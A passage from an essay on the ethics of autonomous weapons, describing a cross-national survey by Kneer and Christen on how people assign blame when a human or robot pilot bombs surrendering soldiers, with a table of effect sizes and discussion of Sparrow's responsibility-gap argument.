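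In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) tested Sparrow's case on 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). In their version, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot is either an experienced human or an autonomous system that can make its own decisions. Participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

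The table gives the difference between the human and robot versions in standard deviations, which measure how much individual ratings vary. The differences in the top and bottom rows are small enough to be due to chance.

| Rating | All | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the bombing | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Pilot's moral responsibility (higher for the human pilot) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
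| General's moral responsibility (higher with the robot pilot) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Average responsibility of pilot and general | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.89 means that someone who read about the human pilot would give a higher rating than someone who read about the robot about 74 percent of the time. People blamed the robot less than the human pilot. Contrary to what Sparrow expected, though, they did blame it, and its average rating was above the middle of the scale overall. They shifted some blame to the general, so the total hardly changed. Even so, they held the general less responsible for the robot's crime than they held the human pilot for his own.

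If the public is willing to blame a robot, a general who launched it recklessly could try to escape accountability by encouraging this. Kneer and Christen cite a 2022 study in which superiors were punished less when they delegated a task to a machine than when they delegated it to a person. Courts might also come under pressure to punish someone for a death that was nobody's fault.

The top row doesn't support Sparrow's claim that killing by robot is especially disrespectful, since people thought the bombing about equally wrong whether a robot or a human did it. But it is only weak evidence against him. Bombing people who are surrendering is so plainly wrong that there may have been little room on the scale to rate the robot's bombing as worse. A better test would use a lawful killing, such as shooting a gunman who is about to murder hostages. Researchers would also need to try it in more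 countries, because all three in this study are rich democracies.

Scheutz and Malle think studying ordinary people's moral expectations is important because robots will face situations in which someone will be harmed whatever the robot does. Such research can help an army predict which decisions will cause outrage and what it will have to explain. It is also directly relevant to arguments like Sparrow's that rely on what people find disrespectful. But it can't establish that a robot is responsible for a killing, because people can blame things that aren't responsible.

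It also can't settle what w should be. Suppose a survey found that the public wanted soldiers to use a higher w than robots in the hostage puzzle, so that a robot should sometimes shoot the man in the room of five when a soldier shouldn't. The parity argument assumes that the same standard applies to both, so its defenders would have to reject the public's view or give up that premise. "It's only a robot" would be a weak justification for the difference, because the man who might be shot by mistake is the same whether a robot or a soldier fires.
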